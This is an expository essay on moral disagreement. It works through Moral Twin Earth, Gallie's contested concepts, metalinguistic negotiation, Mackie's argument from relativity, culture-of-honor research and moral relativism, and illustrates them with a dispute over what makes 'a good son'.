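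In a famous example from 1952, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and translates their word of praise as "good". The missionary applies the word to meek and gentle people, while the cannibals apply it to people who collect many scalps. Hare thought that they plainly disagree, so the word must mean the same to both. He concluded that its meaning lies in commending things, not in describing them. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) disown the story's stereotypes but point out that philosophers still often infer from a disagreement that two people mean the same thing by their words.

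### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this kind of inference against philosophers who think that "right" refers to a natural property, much as "water" refers to H2O. On one such theory, a word refers to whatever regularly causes people to use it. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. People there call it "water", but their word seems to refer to that liquid rather than to H2O. So if we say that water is H2O and they say it isn't, neither group is mistaken.

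Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth. People on Earth call an act right when it produces the most happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth call it right when it follows certain rules, including one against lying. On the causal theory, an Earthling who says that a kind lie is right and a Twin Earthling who says it is wrong should again both be correct. But this time they seem to disagree, so the theory seems false of moral words. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection is fatal to any theory it applies to. Others distrust the intuition behind it, which Horgan and Timmons defend in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

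The same problem could arise within one city. Suppose one of Jayanti's sons phones her every Sunday from abroad and has offered to pay for a cook. Banerjee says he is not a good son, and Jayanti says he is. Banerjee calls men good sons when they keep their parents in their households, while Jayanti calls them good sons when they support whatever life their parents choose. On the causal theory, both statements are true, so there is nothing to argue about. But Banerjee is criticising Jayanti's son, and she is rejecting the criticism.

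### A concept that both sides claim

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought some disputes can go on forever even when both sides argue reasonably. He imagined a game like skittles in which nobody keeps score, and "the champions" are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to win over the others. No rule could settle who deserves the title, because the supporters also disagree about what good play is.

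Gallie thought that art, democracy and the Christian life were concepts of this kind. Democracy, for example, may mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, that all citizens have an equal chance to lead, or that they constantly take part in politics. He gave seven conditions for a contested concept, which we can try out on "a good son":

1. The concept praises an achievement, as "a good son" does.
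2. The achievement has several parts, such as company, money, respect and obedience.
3. People can reasonably rank these parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement changes with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict. Nobody in 1900 could have said how often a good son makes video calls.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
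6. All sides derive their use from an example whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between them plausibly helps to preserve or improve the achievement.

The shared example distinguishes one contested concept from two concepts that people have confused. Banerjee and Jayanti presumably grew up with many of the same stories and customs about sons and mothers, and each can claim to carry on what was best in them. Earth and Moral Twin Earth have no common history, so Gallie's account gives no reason to think their inhabitants are contesting a single concept. It is harder to say whether competition between ideas of a good son has improved anything. It may have made families more thoughtful, or just made old people's lives less secure. Gallie feared that rivalry over the word "democracy" might only inflame conflicts that had other causes.

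Gallie also explained how people can argue rationally without any prospect of agreement. Suppose Jayanti falls ill and her son flies home the same day. A neighbour who was already wavering might reasonably change her mind about him. Banerjee might admit that it counts in the son's favour and still not change his mind. An argument can therefore have some force even for people it doesn't persuade. But Gallie accepted that we need psychology or history to explain why one part of a tradition appealed more to Banerjee and another part to Jayanti.

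### Arguing about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell hold that people can disagree even if they don't mean the same thing by their words. If one person says that a helium nucleus contains one proton, and another replies, "No, there are two," they disagree. Yet on a common view of number words, both sentences are literally true, because anything with two protons has one. The first speaker is wrong only in suggesting that there is exactly one.

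People can also disagree through their choice of words. Two cooks may agree about how hot their chilli is and still argue about whether to call it "spicy". They are settling how to use the word in their kitchen, which matters because cooks tend to stop adding chillies once they have called a dish spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. They also discuss a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides knew what the horse had won. One applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did, so what each said was probably true in his own sense of the word. They disagreed about which sense should carry the honour attached to it.

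The meaning of "torture" matters for more than honour, because it affects what the law allows. An official who counts pain as torture only if it is as bad as the pain of organ failure or death may be right, in his sense of the word, when he says that waterboarding is not torture. Someone who follows the United Nations in counting any severe suffering that an interrogator inflicts to get information still has good reason to keep arguing with him.

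On this account, Banerjee and Jayanti may mean different things by "a good son" and both speak truly, but still disagree about which concept people should use to decide whom to praise. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling disagree in the same way, and did so even before they met, because each already had a view about which concept people should live by. Our feeling that they disagree is therefore poor evidence that their words have the same meaning, which makes the Moral Twin Earth argument much weaker.

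Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. This seems right. Jayanti could stop using the phrase "a good son" and still think Banerjee was wrong to expect her son to come home. Two editors could argue about how to use "spicy" in a cookbook without differing in their values. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, suggests that speakers share the core of a word's meaning, which they need to coordinate their actions, and can dispute the rest.

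Another difficulty is that people who argue about which concept they should use seem to need the same meaning for "should". Plunkett and Sundell recognise that basic words like "ought" and "good" are the hardest cases for their account, but still deny that disagreement proves a shared meaning. Perhaps people only need to share a practical question. Banerjee and Jayanti both have to decide how to treat sons like hers, and they can't both get their way about whether the neighbours should reproach him.

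### Mackie's argument from relativity

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie took it for granted that people in different societies really disagree about right and wrong, and asked what best explains it. Secular Frontier's *What Is the Logical Structure of Mackie’s Anti-Moral Realism Argument?* (2014) notes that he never set out his premises formally. His argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) runs roughly as follows:

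1. Moral codes vary a great deal between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. One explanation is that there are objective values and that most people perceive them badly.
3. Another is that people's moral views reflect the ways of life they take part in.
4. The second explanation is better. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse.
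5. So we have some reason to doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, and that this doesn't show there are no facts about the stars. But he thought scientists disagree because they have too little evidence, and that this doesn't plausibly explain disagreements about monogamy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* also stresses how hard moral disagreements are to resolve. Mackie thought that people who make moral judgements claim that those judgements are objectively true, and that all of them are false because nothing is objectively right or wrong, so he was not a relativist.

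The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A way of life can cause a belief and also give people good evidence for it, as when fishermen learn from their work which currents are dangerous. People who live in monogamous marriages may learn something about what is good about monogamy, though they learn little about the alternatives. Some people also reject the way of life they grew up in, as many opponents of slavery did. Mackie replied that reformers usually extend rules they already accept. That is often true, but we would expect the same of people who were gradually discovering something.

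### Different facts or different values

The usual reply to Mackie is that people apply the same principles to different circumstances, or hold different beliefs about the facts. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what would make them eat their dead fathers, and they said nothing would. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who did eat theirs, what would persuade them to burn the bodies as the Greeks did, and they cried out in horror. Both peoples apparently wanted to honour their dead. Mackie answered that people don't usually reach their moral views by applying a general principle. He thought some things simply strike people as wrong, and that these things vary from person to person.

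Some disputes are also hard to trace to a disagreement about facts. In the 1940s the American philosopher Richard Brandt lived among the Hopi of Arizona and learned that children there tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain their attitude, such as that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for their suffering, but didn't find one. He concluded, with some hesitation, that the Hopi and many white Americans had a basic disagreement about how to treat animals.

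John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008), in *How to Argue about Disagreement*, give an example backed by more data. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white men in the American South are readier than northerners to answer an insult with violence. They traced this to settlers who lived by herding in places with little law. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so a herder needs a reputation for retaliating.

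Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues ran three experiments, reported in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), on white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. Each experiment had between 83 and 173 participants. An accomplice of the researchers bumped into some of the students as they walked down a corridor and called each of them an "asshole". Observers thought that 65% of the insulted northerners were more amused than angry, but only 15% of the insulted southerners. In another experiment, cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 42% in other southerners. It rose by 33% in insulted northerners and 39% in other northerners.

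In the third experiment, a very large man walked towards the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners usually stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but those who had just been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

Anger is not the same as moral approval, so these results don't show that southerners think violence is right. Other evidence is more direct. In surveys, southern white men were no more likely to approve of violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of it in self-defence, in answer to an insult or to discipline children. Cohen and Nisbett also sent employers letters in the name of a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than northern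 ones, but not when the applicant's crime was car theft.

Doris and Plakias argue that better information would not remove this disagreement, since northerners and southerners can agree about what the man said and what the applicant did. But their circumstances may differ. In the experiments, southerners were more likely to think that a witness to the insult considered them less manly. If they were right about how other southerners would react, an insult does more damage to a man's reputation in the South. A northerner could accept all this and still think a reputation is not worth a man's life. So northerners and southerners probably do give reputation different weights, though the difference is smaller than the cortisol figures suggest.

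Later research has partly supported the historical explanation. Pauline Grosjean's *A History of Violence* (2014) found more homicide today in southern counties where more Scots or Scots-Irish people had settled by 1790. But *Herding and Homicide* (2000), by Chu, Rivera and Loftin, found little support for the link between herding land and killings by white men in the rural South. *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2021), a worldwide study by Cao, Enke and colleagues, found more stories of violence and revenge in the folklore of peoples who had depended on herding. If the explanation is correct, it supports Mackie's argument, because it traces a moral view to a way of life.

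### Accidents and intentions in ten societies

Many psychologists had assumed that people everywhere blame someone less for unintended harm. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption in two Western societies and eight small-scale ones, including hunter-gatherers and herders. According to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*, the study had 322 participants, or only about 32 per society.

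The researchers told people stories and asked how bad the person in each one was. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because it looks like his own. In another, a man puts insecticide in the local water, either knowing it is poison or believing it is safe. The other stories were about hitting a stranger and eating forbidden food. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused reasonable mistakes, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some societies, people judged poisoning the water by mistake as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as doing it knowingly.

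The lead researcher later argued that this moral difference is narrower than it looks. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, deny that any known society ignores people's states of mind in general. Every society in the 2016 study at least partly excused a man who hit somebody in self-defence or because he had to get past him to put out a fire. The importance of intentions varied about as much between stories as between societies. Differences in how societies judged particular stories accounted for about twice as much of the variation as either.

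Barrett and Saxe also suggest that people may be judging the facts differently. Where water is scarce, putting anything into it may seem reckless, so "I thought it was safe" is a poor excuse. Americans reason similarly about someone whose pet tiger escapes, since their law makes the owner pay however careful he was. A rule that a killer's family must compensate the victim's family, whether or not he meant to kill, may serve to restore peace rather than assign blame. Researchers who looked for such rules in old ethnographies found them in 16 of the 38 societies with enough information.

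Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe on the whole community, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish carefully between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and on purpose. They recognise intentions in cases of incest too, but think that incest also raises a more troubling question than who is to blame.

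These points don't explain every difference. Barrett and Saxe describe a reanalysis in which people in societies with tighter kinship ties excused mistakes less. In another study, indigenous Fijians judged accidental harm more severely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. Such differences could reflect a greater concern with outcomes or a stricter idea of reasonable care, and the stories used in studies so far don't fully separate the two.

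### Relativism about moral codes

Some relativists conclude from differences like these that no moral code applies to everybody. The American Anthropological Association came close to this view in 1947, when the United Nations was preparing its declaration of human rights. In a statement written mostly by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, the association argued that respect for individuals requires respect for cultures, because people develop their personalities through their culture. It also said that nobody had found a scientific way to rank cultures. Finally, it argued that standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's values could not apply to all mankind.

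The statement was a reasonable warning, since colonial powers still ruled much of the world and had often described their own customs as universal values. But its argument is weak, because the lack of a scientific ranking of cultures doesn't imply that every culture deserves respect. Respect for other cultures is itself a value, and some cultures reject it. The statement also expressed the hope that people whose governments denied them a political voice might use their own cultural values to resist. Critics at the time thought that this implicitly introduced a standard for judging cultures. In 1999 the association adopted a new declaration, which treats people's capacity for culture as the basis of a universal right and commits anthropologists to oppose any society that denies that right to some of its members.

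Bernard Williams thought it was inconsistent to infer from relativism that everybody ought to be tolerant. In "The Truth in Relativism" (1974) he defended a more limited view. We face a real choice about another way of life only if we could adopt it without deceiving ourselves or losing our grip on reality. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams thought we can notice how such lives differ from ours, but that calling them right or wrong has little point. He later called this the relativism of distance. Living cultures are now in such close contact that this relativism applies mostly to the past, so it gives Banerjee no reason to withhold judgement about Jayanti.

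Ordinary moral judgement has something in common with this view. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it, and found substantial evidence that they do. But people may just care less about distant wrongs. We could not go back to owning slaves as the Athenians did, yet it makes sense to say that Athenian slavery was unjust. Many of the slaves had reason to say so at the time. Williams allowed that justice might be an exception.

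David Wong's *Natural Moralities* (2006) bases relativism more firmly on human needs. Wong thinks that people developed morality to make cooperation possible and to help individuals lead worthwhile lives. Human nature limits which moralities can do this. For example, an adequate morality needs some norm of returning benefits, because few people would go on helping others who never helped them. People must also be able to justify the morality to those who live under it without relying on falsehoods. This excludes a code that tells slaves they are naturally inferior. But Wong thinks more than one morality passes these tests, so there is no single true morality. One may put community first, for instance, and another individual rights.

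Wong goes further than the pluralist's claim that there are many values, because he thinks that what someone ought to do can depend on which adequate morality applies to her. He supports this view by pointing out that people who understand a rival morality often feel less sure that their own priorities are the only reasonable ones. People do have that experience, but we would also expect it if there were one correct weighting of values and nobody could tell what it was. Wong's view also brings back the problem of Moral Twin Earth. If "ought" refers to the norms of one adequate morality for Banerjee and another for Jayanti, they may both speak truly. Wong could borrow Plunkett and Sundell's answer that Banerjee and Jayanti still disagree about which norms to live by.

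### Who speaks for a culture

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that cultures are neither self-contained nor united in their moral views, and that anthropologists who report what "the Hopi" believe have usually relied on some Hopi more than others. She also doubts that anyone has shown a moral disagreement to be fundamental. To show this about the birds, Brandt would have needed to know what the game meant to those who allowed it and whether other Hopi objected. Many Americans at the time also treated animals cruelly, so Brandt may partly have been comparing what some Americans professed with what some Hopi did.

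Moody-Adams's objection is most damaging to the 1947 statement. If the standards of Bengali culture decide whether a widow may wear red, Jayanti seems to be wrong by definition because most of her neighbours disapprove, even though she is as Bengali as they are. A relativist could say that the majority decides, but then every reformer is wrong until most people agree with her. If the relativist instead allows each group of dissenters its own standards, every person soon has a separate morality, and it is unclear how anybody could be mistaken. Wong's relativism is less vulnerable to this objection, since a morality can fail his tests even if everyone in a society accepts it, and dissenters can argue that it does.

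Mackie can also accept much of what Moody-Adams says, because his first premise includes disagreement within a society. But such disagreement makes his explanation harder to apply. Banerjee and Jayanti share much of their way of life, so we need to know what else led them to different views. Her sons' emigration is one possible reason. The honour studies are less open to Moody-Adams's objection because they report how many people in each group reacted in a certain way, and some of the southerners laughed.

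### When disagreement presupposes common ground

Disagreement is direct evidence against the claim that everybody holds a certain value, but only indirect evidence against the claim that a value is universal in Sen's sense, meaning that everybody has reason to hold it whether or not they do. To infer from disagreement that people have different reasons, we need something like Mackie's claim about the best explanation. That claim is more convincing when people face the same question in similar circumstances, know the same facts, understand each other's position and still differ. The case of the sympathetic southern employers comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the case of the man who poisoned the water does not, because people may have disagreed about how careful he should have been.

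Even then, the disagreement is mainly evidence of how much weight people give different values. It is little evidence of what they need, since people can be wrong about that. If northerners and southerners disagree about whether a man needs his neighbours' respect, we can learn more by looking at what happens to men who lose it than by counting opinions.

Disagreement can't easily be used against the claim that people can describe their values in shared terms, because people who disagree must at least be answering the same question. Davidson's argument about interpretation makes the same point about beliefs in general. A student in Ohio who has never heard of the custom has no view about whether a Bengali widow may wear red, so he doesn't yet disagree with Jayanti's neighbours. Once he learns what they are arguing about, he may take Jayanti's side and disagree with them. It would count against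 shared terms if he could never learn this, however patiently they explained it.
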